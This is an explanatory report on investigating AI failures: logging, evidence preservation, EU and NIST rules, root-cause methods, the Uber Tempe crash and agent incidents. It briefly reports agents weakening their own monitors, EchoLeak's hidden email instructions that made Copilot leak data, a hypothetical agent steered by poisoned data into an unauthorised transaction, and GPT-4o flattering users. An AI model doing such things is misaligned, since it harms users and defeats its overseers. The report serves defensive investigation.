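A system can fail even after its developers have tested it well or proved some of its properties. An investigator then has to work from whatever records survive. Glenn Rodriguez found the mistake on his COMPAS form but, without the weights, couldn't show how much it mattered. Someone investigating an AI agent may lack far more, including the documents the agent read, the replies it got from other programs, and the model itself.

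### Why ordinary logs fall short

An ordinary server log records who sent a request, when, and whether the server answered. A lender that uses a published scorecard only has to also record the applicant's answers and the card's version for anyone to be able to recalculate the score. But rerunning a system built on a language model with the same input may give a different result.

Language models usually produce text by picking each word, or part of a word, at random from the likely candidates. Suppose a lender's agent misreads a particular payslip in 2% of runs. An investigator who reruns the agent 20 times on the recorded inputs has a two-in-three chance of seeing no error, and would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing one. The investigator therefore needs a record of the agent's actual output, because 20 reruns without an error don't show that it read the payslip correctly on the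 day.

The information an agent uses also changes. Before they answer, many agents search a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents that staff keep editing. Some agents also save notes from earlier conversations. If a firm rents its model over the internet, the provider may update or withdraw it before anyone investigates.

Firms are often mistaken about which logs they have. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue investigates cases where employees used AI tools without permission. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), she describes clients who told her, three days after she requested their logs, that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. The firewall's record of connections to the AI tools is usually the first evidence to disappear, and it is often the clearest sign of what data left the company.

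### What the provider, the firm and the regulator can each find out

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigations by what the investigator can reach. White-box access includes the model's weights, training data and training settings. Grey-box access covers the records of the model's use, such as logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. An investigator with black-box access has only inputs, outputs and timing. (These terms describe the investigator's position. A developer can have white-box access to a neural network whose calculation nobody, including the developer, can follow.)

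Their example is an invented financial advice firm that uses an agent built on another company's language model. Over several weeks the agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have planted bad examples in the data used to adapt the model to its task, or a false document in the retrieval store. The agent may have followed instructions hidden in text it read. The provider may have updated the model, or the checks on transactions may have been too weak.

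| Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Weights, training data and settings | The steering is linked to planted training examples | High |
| Advice firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, client history, retrieval store, tool calls | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
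| Regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and version names, plus whatever the firm hands over | The agent's behaviour was systematically harmful, but the cause could be in the model or in its inputs | Low |

The regulator also learns that the provider has already updated the model, so its tests may run on a different system from the one that caused the harm. Under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposal, the firm's incident report would give a separate confidence level for each claim.

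The provider does better than the firm partly because of the cause Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose. If a false document had been responsible, the firm could have removed it, replayed the conversations and seen the steering stop, while the provider would have found nothing wrong with the weights. White-box methods that link a behaviour to particular training examples are also approximate in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat their results as indications rather than proof of a cause. They call their framework a first scaffold and acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated it on a body of real investigations.

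### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, collecting the contents of the processor and memory before those of disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, starting with the evidence that disappears soonest.

| | Evidence | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processor memory with the model's intermediate results | The next request may overwrite it, and capturing it usually takes tools installed beforehand |
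| 2 | The full text given to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents | Usually lost with the request unless the system logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Requires a capture program running at the time |
| 4 | Working memory of the computer that runs the agent | Possible in principle, but forensic tools don't yet handle it well |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually easy if someone switched logging on |
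| 6 | The retrieval store | Easy to copy, but the copy shows the store only as it is that day |
| 7 | The agent's saved memory and record of its actions | Depends on whether the agent's software saves them |
| 8 | Model weights | Stable, but often only the provider has them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The most stable, and often the hardest to reach |

Investigators should first collect the evidence they can reach that is likely to disappear soonest, even if longer-lasting evidence would explain more. Training data, for example, will probably still exist next week.

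The evidence that best explains a failure is often evidence that the firm using the model doesn't have. Finding out why the pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma required the training data and its history, which a hospital that had only bought the model would not have had. A log of the model's predictions could not have revealed the reason. A firm can record some of the other evidence itself, but only if it starts before the failure.

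### A minimum record for one decision

An organisation has little control over the training data of a model it rents, but it can decide in advance what to save for each decision. Suppose a lender uses an agent to fill in the application form and a published scorecard to make the decision. The lender refuses one applicant, and she complains four months later.

| Item | What the lender saved |
|---|---|
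| Time | 14 May, 10:32:07 to 10:32:41, with a time for each step |
| Inputs | The application, the payslips as she uploaded them, and the agent's instructions |
| Model version | The exact release of the language model, and version 3 of the scorecard |
| Settings | The language model's randomness setting and the scorecard's pass mark |
| Retrieved material | The full text of the income rules the agent looked up |
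| Tool calls | A request to a payroll service and its reply: €3,200 a month |
| Output | A form giving €2,300 a month, the score, and a refusal |
| Human action | A loan officer confirmed the refusal after nine seconds without opening the payslips |

The payslips and the payroll service agree on €3,200, so the agent must have swapped two digits when it filled in the form. An investigator can enter the correct income into version 3 of the scorecard to find out whether the applicant should have received the loan, without running the language model. If the lender had saved only the form and the refusal, nobody could tell whether the agent, the payroll service or the applicant had made the mistake.

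The lender has to save the text of the rules the agent retrieved, because a link opens only the current version. If the agent consults the same rules in 100,000 decisions, the lender can save space by storing each version once and putting a short reference to it in each record. The lender also has to keep records of decisions that seem unremarkable at the time. If a hospital logs only the alerts from a sepsis alarm, for example, it will have no record of the patients the alarm missed.

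Even this record may not allow an exact replay. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an output can also depend on the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) or on which model the provider's software sent the request to. An investigator can still compare the saved inputs, tool replies and output.

### Showing that nobody has changed the record

The applicant may suspect that the lender edited the record after she complained. A hash, which is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, can help to settle this. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing 2,300 to 3,200 in the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a matching hash. If the lender deposits the hash with an outside organisation on 14 May, anyone with the record can recompute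 the hash in September and check whether it matches.

Records can also form a chain, in which each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

hashₙ = H(recordₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Changing or removing an old record then changes every later hash. The lender could still recompute the whole chain or delete the latest records, so it needs to deposit the latest hash elsewhere from time to time. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the deposit, not that what the agent logged was true.

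A custody record lists who has held a piece of evidence, when they passed it on and what they did with it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the usual practice as hashing evidence when it is collected, storing it where nobody can change it, and logging every transfer. This works well for weights or payslips, but a retrieval store keeps changing, so the firm has to hash a dated copy, which may already differ from what the agent consulted.

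A firm that rents a model usually has only the version name that the provider reports, and the provider may have changed the model behind that name. Hashes and custody records can't establish which version produced an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard version attestation, meaning a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. A provider could, for example, sign a statement with each response that contained hashes of the weights, the settings and the response. The signature would prove that the provider made the statement but not that it was true, so an auditor would need to check the running system occasionally. The provider would also have to keep its old models, because an investigator who had identified the model that failed couldn't test it without the weights.

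A system should not be able to alter the records of its own behaviour. An agent with permission to edit files might overwrite its log while clearing space. An executive of the security company Mitiga writes that agents have weakened their own monitors, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a response to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He recommends relying on logs made by the systems an agent acts on, and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be checked. In the loan example, the payroll service's log would show that it replied €3,200 even if the agent's log gave another figure. The lender can also send its records to storage that accepts new entries but no changes and is controlled by people who don't run the agent.

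### Recorders for aircraft and robots

For decades, airliners have carried flight data recorders in cases that can survive a crash, and the crew can't edit the recordings. American rules require the recorder on a newer airliner to save at least 88 kinds of measurement, such as airspeed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and to keep the last 25 hours of data. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. ("Black box" is used here in the aviation sense of a recorder that investigators open.) Winfield later helped write a draft transparency standard that calls for a similar log.

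A robot's recorder would be harder to interpret than an aircraft's. Altitude means the same thing in every aircraft, but a robot's internal state depends on its design, so investigators would need a common format or the maker's help. A recorder in a home would also store images and sounds of the people who live there.

How long records must be kept depends on how soon people notice a failure. People notice an aircraft crash at once, so 25 hours of records is usually enough, and it might be enough for a robot that knocks someone over. The refused loan applicant took four months to complain. A made-up tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to the TechRadar article. In either case, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left from the time of the failure.

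### What EU law will require

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control. The minimum period is six months, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also requires the system's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

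These duties don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the EU AI Act in July, partly in response to delays in preparing technical standards. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

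The Act does not specify most of what the log must contain. According to aai-institute's guide for developers, what to log depends on the system's purpose and the results of a risk assessment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun read Article 12 as requiring enough information to reconstruct how the system functioned, but the text requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A lender could probably meet that standard with less than the minimum record above.

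Article 12 lists the minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must show the start and end of each use, the database, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the model version. It also leaves out inputs that produced no match, so if the system failed to recognise someone, an investigator might have no image to examine.

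Keeping records for six months would cover the hypothetical loan complaint, but some complaints come later. American fair-lending rules generally require lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months.

### The gaps that NIST's workshop found

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, published on 2 November, about a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and devices may miss malicious instructions in a prompt or a change in a model's behaviour. They also found incidents hard to reproduce, because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. The records needed to investigate may belong to a model provider, a reseller or a cloud company, and the customer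 may have no right to see them.

The workshop's programme, NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), includes several warnings about missing evidence. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as "often unlogged". Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, argued that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident, apparently meaning the information needed to reproduce it. Both companies have a commercial interest, but the academics Dehghantanha and Homayoun reach much the same conclusion. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity, and found that the AI records lacked information about the systems involved and relied on second-hand accounts.

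NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its log-management guidance to cover forensic evidence, but MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines. The voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October already include collecting and retaining evidence, though mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

### Privacy and trade secrets

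According to MeriTalk, participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool calls for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The loan record contains payslips, and a hospital's record would contain test results. A more complete record is more useful to investigators, but it also exposes more information if it is stolen. EU data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose.

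The lender can keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. It could delete the payslips once the period for complaints has passed but keep the model version and settings for years, since these reveal little about the applicant. If someone complains or an error comes to light, the lender should stop deleting records of the affected decisions. It can also encrypt the documents and require two people to approve each request to open them.

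Hashing does not make personal data anonymous. If a record contains only the hash of a monthly income in whole euros, a thief can hash every number up to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Appending a long random number to the income before hashing prevents this, provided the thief doesn't get the random number too. After the lender deletes the original file, an investigator can still use its hash to check a copy that the applicant kept.

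Trade secrets are less of a technical obstacle, because investigators rarely need to take the model away. A hash of a large model's weights reveals nothing useful about them, and the provider can replay cases on its own premises while the investigator watches. A lender that publishes its scorecard has no secret model to protect, and can store each old version in a few lines of text.

Persuading a provider to keep retired models and help investigators is harder, since the evidence may show that the provider was at fault. A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, and Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that the contract may otherwise not cover cooperation with investigations. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle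 a major claim. A customer whose insurance payout depended on such a report would have a financial reason to negotiate access to the provider's records in advance.

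## How investigators find causes beyond the model

A complete record shows what a system did, but it rarely shows why nobody stopped the harm. In the loan example, the payslips and the payroll service's reply prove that the agent swapped two digits. They don't show why a loan officer confirmed the refusal after nine seconds, or why the lender relied on such a quick check.

### The order of work

The lender first has to contain the harm by stopping the agent's forms from leading to refusals. It copies the evidence before anyone repairs the system, because a repair can erase the conditions that caused the failure. It then sets the scope of the investigation. A search for other forms that don't match the payroll service's data might find 40 more applicants, which would show that an apparent accident was a recurring fault.

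Next, the investigators build a timeline from all the records, correcting for clocks that disagree. The timeline should start well before the failure. If the lender doubled each officer's daily caseload in March, that belongs in the timeline of an error in May. The investigators then list contributing factors, and should include even unlikely ones at this stage.

Each factor is a guess until someone tests it. If the caseload mattered, officers should have missed more errors after March than before. If the layout of one employer's payslips contributed to the agent's error, the agent should misread those payslips more often than others over several hundred runs. Once the investigators know which factors mattered, they recommend changes, each with a deadline and a person responsible. Months later, somebody checks whether the changes were made and whether they work, for instance by submitting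 a form with a deliberate error to see whether anyone catches it.

Companies often neglect this last check. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* describes a typical software post-mortem as an hour-long meeting that turns to repairs in its last ten minutes. Someone photographs the list on the whiteboard, and the repairs then compete with new features for the engineers' time. In survey data the article cites, 91% of respondents said the core purpose of a post-mortem was to record such repairs.

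The author also spent three months observing 12 engineers at a company that put less weight on the list. Its post-mortems focused on how people had understood the system during the incident and where they had disagreed. One revealed that a customer-support team in another state was handling many security problems but couldn't contact the security engineers, which a list of code repairs would probably have missed. Because the author chose the company for its high performance, the study can't show that this style of post-mortem caused that performance.

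### Five whys, fault trees and CAST

The simplest method is to keep asking why, usually about five times, a practice that Toyota made famous in its factories. Why did the lender refuse the applicant? The form understated her income. Why did nobody correct it? The officer didn't open the payslips. Why didn't the officer open them? The officer had 200 forms to confirm that day. Why were there so many? Managers assumed that the agent rarely made mistakes. Why did they assume that? The supplier had tested the agent only on clean, typed payslips.

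The five whys method takes very little effort and gets people to look beyond the first answer. But it follows a single chain of causes, which depends on who is asking. An engineer who asked why the form was wrong, instead of why nobody corrected it, would turn to the language model next and might never learn about the caseload.

A fault tree can show several causes at once. The engineer puts the harm at the top and works down to the events that could produce it. Below an AND gate, every event has to happen. Below an OR gate, one is enough. Consider only the forms on which the agent has entered a wrong income. A software check against the payroll service misses 1% of these errors, and the loan officer misses 5% (the numbers are invented). If the two safeguards fail independently, both miss the error in

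0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05% of cases.

But the payroll service is unavailable for 0.5% of forms. The software check then lets the form through, and the officer's screen shows the agent's own figure where the payroll figure should be. Both safeguards fail from a shared cause, and the total becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55% of cases.

Out of 100,000 wrong forms, about 550 get through instead of 50. Halving the software check's own failure rate would only lower the total from 0.55% to 0.52%, while removing the shared cause would bring it down to 0.05%. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The lender would measure failure rates of about 1.5% and 5.5%, multiply them, and expect both to fail in 0.08% of cases, when the actual rate is nearly seven times that.

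A fault tree contains only the events its author thought of, and it works best for parts that either work or break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for accidents in which every part may have worked as designed. Investigators begin by drawing the control structure, which includes everyone and everything that should have kept the system safe, from the software up to the regulator. For each control, they ask what it was supposed to do, what it did instead, and why. If the control is a person, they ask why the action made sense to that person at the time. They also look for faults in the connections, such as a manager who never received reports of missed errors.

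CAST takes much longer than five whys and gives no probabilities. It also has no natural stopping point, since an investigator can always continue from the lender to its regulator and then to the legislature. Someone has to decide which controls are close enough to the failure to be worth studying.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline built from the car's records and cameras.

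| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
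| 1.2 | A bicycle again, directly ahead; the software detects an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as standing still or as moving along the next lane, and didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The system reported no faults during the trip, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing.

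The braking design was a separate problem. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't warn the operator that this second had begun. The design also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds, which was more than the time left before impact. If the system calculated that it couldn't avoid a collision within its limits, it only slowed the car gently. Braking hard as soon as the system detected the emergency would have made the impact much slower, even if it hadn't prevented it.

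The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

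The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. Records showed that the phone had streamed a television programme throughout the trip and that she hadn't touched the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash. She spent 34% of her driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

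In a CAST analysis, investigators would then ask why she could watch television at work. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and people who supervise reliable machines tend to stop paying attention. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings. They had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones in the 11 months to February 2018, so they knew about the danger. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department.

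Arizona required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car. The federal road safety regulator asked companies for safety reports, but companies didn't have to submit them or get them approved.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight. A drawback of this ranking is that it puts the operator's inattention first, even though the agency's own findings show why Uber should have expected it.

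### What a report on the software would have missed

Two weeks before the NTSB announced the cause, Fortune (2019) opened an article by reporting that Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers. Investigators who stopped there would have recommended programming the software to recognise jaywalkers and to keep their earlier positions in memory. Uber made both changes. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

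The software report would therefore have identified a real cause, and fixing it might have prevented this crash. But the next error could have involved a fallen cyclist or a child behind a parked car, and the car would still have had a delay before emergency braking, no help from Volvo's system, and one operator whom nobody was watching. In a fault tree, Volvo's braking and the second employee would each have a 100% chance of failing, because Uber had removed both safeguards. The two decisions shared a cause, which was that nobody at Uber had the sole job of judging whether the remaining safeguards were enough.

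Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber turned Volvo's automatic braking back on, removed the one-second delay and returned to two employees per car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. Only one of the NTSB's six recommendations was for Uber, and it concerned the company's safety management. The others went to the state of Arizona, the federal regulator and an association of state motor vehicle officials. The NTSB (2019) wrote to the federal regulator on 11 December. Uber expected its new safety management system to take four or five years. Well before it was due to be finished, in December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

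### Three kinds of cause in an agent's failure

Agents can fail in ways that a braking system can't, such as by obeying an instruction hidden in an email. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan adapt methods that accident investigators use for human error, and sort the causes of agent failures into three kinds. Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the agent reveal confidential data without the user doing anything.

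| Kind of cause | What it covers | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, feedback and methods; the developer's standing instructions; the software around the model | The surrounding software didn't filter out the instructions or block the leak |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent encounters | The agent could read an inbox that contained the attacker's email |
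| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act | The agent may have taken the instructions for the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway |

Ezell and his co-authors use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. Such an error is closest to the harm in the chain of causes, but it results from system and contextual factors. An investigator who has established that the agent misunderstood an email still has to find out which of these factors led to the misunderstanding.

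The two possible cognitive errors in EchoLeak might need different repairs. If the agent couldn't distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, developers could mark outside text more clearly. If it recognized the attacker's instructions and followed them anyway, developers would have to change how it responds to them. Public information doesn't show which error occurred. The agent's written reasoning might, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

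Some failures arise from several system factors acting together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately could therefore have missed the problem.

The framework seems weaker on management. It would class the braking delay in the Tempe crash as a system factor, but it has no obvious place for the cut to one operator or the unwatched recordings. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an older aviation scheme that the framework's creators cite, has separate levels for supervision and the organisation. An investigator could combine it with the agent framework, or use CAST for the company and the agent framework for the software.

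### Twenty-two silent failures

Investigators can't examine a failure until someone notices it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examined 22 failures that automated monitoring had missed, some for 13 hours and one for 60 days. All occurred in a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and sends the results to its owner. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks, which kept passing during most of the failures.

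Wu divides the causes into a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. One nightly job used a language model to find themes in summaries of about 290 notes. The trigger was a malformed character in one note, which caused a request to fail. The amplifier was a logging mistake that put the error messages where the summaries should have been. The language model turned those messages into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to its owner as an ordinary digest. The concealer was the lack of any check for error messages among the summaries, which meant that no alarm went off.

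Removing the malformed character would have fixed only the trigger, and another note would eventually contain one. Sending the error messages elsewhere broke the chain. Wu reports that whenever a failure recurred, the earlier repair had fixed only the trigger.

In the 60-day case, a backup kept failing and the investigators ruled out six explanations in turn. The computer's security settings were blocking both the backup program and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the investigators took to mean nothing was wrong. An investigator should therefore check that a tool can detect a problem before trusting it to rule that problem out. Wu's team found 67 automated checks that had run no code for months, and the team now tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault the check should catch.

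People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. In 12 of the 15, the cause was a kind of problem that none of those checks covered. Checks added afterwards would stop 13 from happening again.

These figures describe one system over eight weeks, with an unusually attentive owner. The study excludes failures that the software tests caught early, which makes the tests look worse, and it can't include failures still hidden. No independent researcher checked the classifications. Anthropic's Claude, which helped build the system, also helped write the post-mortems and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The post-mortems are public, so others can check them. The division into trigger, amplifier and concealer is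 useful whatever the true percentages, because it leads investigators to look for a repair beyond the first event.

### What many incidents can show

A collection of incidents can show which problems recur. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents over three months in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, and about 20% in the computers it runs on. Timeouts made up about 40% of the software failures. Engineers can use such figures to decide what to fix first.

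The figures are less useful for explaining a particular failure, because the study gave each incident a single cause. If several factors contributed, the researchers chose the one that came first in the incident summary. Under that rule, the Tempe crash could go into either of two categories, because the NTSB's account of the crash mentions the software's failure to classify Herzberg before the operator's phone, but its statement of probable cause begins with the operator. Ranganathan and colleagues relabelled 31 incidents as a check and got the same answer about 90% of the time. That shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the first factor mattered most.

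How researchers choose incidents also affects the results. Automated monitoring detected about 74% of the Microsoft incidents, while people noticed most of the incidents in Wu's study. Wu included only failures that the monitoring had missed, so the two studies don't conflict. Sidhu and colleagues cite another study of cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents.

Public databases depend heavily on news reports, so whoever classifies an incident often has to infer its cause. Two crashes of self-driving cars may get the same label even though one car braked unexpectedly and the other misread a stop sign. The databases also don't record how often each system ran without trouble. Ten reports about one product and two about another don't show which is more dangerous if the first has a hundred times as many users.

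Past incidents can also draw attention away from the next serious one. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, usually from behind, so a team that set priorities by the number of past incidents would have worked on rear-end collisions. None of the 37 involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

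### Blame, learning and liability

The main argument for blameless post-mortems is that people are more candid when they don't expect punishment. A blameless report on the Tempe crash would still state that the operator was watching television, but would treat this as something to explain. Calling a meeting blameless doesn't always make it so. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* suggests that whether people believe a reminder that the meeting is blameless may depend on who else is in the room.

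Critics object that blameless reports let the people responsible avoid accountability. A report can describe a manager's decision to save money as a "staffing factor", as if nobody had made it. The assumption that everyone meant well may also be false. In Robodebt, government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that income averaging didn't fit the law.

Defenders reply that one proceeding can look for lessons while another decides liability. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Police and prosecutors investigate separately, and injured people can sue with other evidence. In November 2019, when the NTSB was about to name the cause of the Tempe crash, the Associated Press (2019) reported that the county attorney hadn't decided whether to charge the operator. The Robodebt commission separated learning from liability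 within a single inquiry by publishing its findings and putting its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter.

The separation is imperfect. The bar on NTSB reports covers only civil suits, so a witness who fears prosecution still has a reason to keep quiet. Companies' own post-mortems may have no such protection, and Ezell and his co-authors note that uncertainty about liability can discourage firms from documenting incidents fully.

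Separate proceedings can also reach different results. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The public learned about the missing second employee, the unwatched recordings and the disabled brakes mainly from the NTSB's investigation, which assigned no blame. The NTSB had no power to punish anyone for them, so the critics' objection applies here more to the prosecutors' decisions than to the NTSB's report.

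## How a wrong output is traced in different kinds of model

Suppose an applicant who earns €3,200 a month applies to three lenders, and each refuses her after using an income of €2,300. One lender uses a scorecard, another uses a large ensemble of decision trees, and the last leaves the whole decision to an AI agent. All three kept full records. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

### The scorecard

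The scorecard lender refuses anyone with 4 points or more.

| Condition | Points | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under €2,500 a month | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed payment in the past year | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses over 80% of available credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less than a year at current address | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 2 |

The investigator checks each entry against the documents, finds the wrong income and redoes the sum. The lender should have approved the loan, and the applicant can confirm this herself. If every entry had been right, the investigator would have compared the points in the software with those on the lender's approved card. A mistyped weight, such as 3 points for a recent move instead of 1, is easy to spot that way.

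The sum doesn't show why a recent move is worth a point. Credit officers may have chosen it from experience, or a search program may have picked it because it fitted past loans slightly better than length of employment did. Another card in the Rashomon set might leave it out and lead to approval for people refused under this card. To judge whether the point is justified, the investigator needs the loan records behind the card and the requirements the developers gave the search program. The card also doesn't show how the income came to be wrong.

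### The tree ensemble

The second lender's model combines 500 trees and uses 60 facts about each applicant. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%. The investigator runs the saved inputs through the saved model and gets the original 31% again, because an ordinary tree ensemble makes no random choices when it predicts. When she corrects the income to €3,200, the risk falls to 22%. This shows that the wrong income was enough to cause the refusal, although she can't follow how the 500 trees used it.

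Her work is harder if all the inputs are right and the refusal still looks wrong. She can change the inputs one at a time, using SHAP values to decide where to start, but perhaps no single change brings the risk below 25%, because the trees respond to a combination of inputs.

The investigator can also search the training data for past borrowers who end up in the same leaves as the applicant in most of the trees, because their outcomes strongly affected the applicant's predicted risk. Suppose 50 of the 80 closest matches come from one branch, where staff recorded repaid loans as defaults. The investigator corrects those records and retrains the model, and the applicant's predicted risk drops to 18%. Training often involves random choices, so she should also retrain several times on the uncorrected records. If the predicted risk stays near 31% each time, the bad records are very probably the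 cause.

### The agent

The agent's transcript contains the payslips, the payroll service's reply giving an income of €3,200, a two-year-old rental form giving €2,300, and the agent's written reasoning that an income of €2,300 is too low. The investigator runs the agent 300 times on the same material, and it refuses the loan 60 times. Without the rental form, it refuses 3 times in 300. She then puts the form back with its figure changed to €3,200, and again gets 3 refusals. The old figure, not the extra document itself, therefore raises the refusal rate from 1% to 20%.

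This still doesn't prove that the form caused the original refusal, since the agent sometimes refuses without it. If removing the form never causes a refusal, about 19 in 20 refusals like hers wouldn't have happened without it. Removing one document at a time can also miss a cause. If two documents both gave €2,300, removing either one might change nothing, so the investigator would have to remove both at once.

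### How many runs a replay needs

If a failure occurs in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the investigator needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, this gives 298.07, so she needs 299 runs. Twenty runs would have only an 18% chance of showing it. For a failure rate of 0.1%, she needs 2,995 runs.

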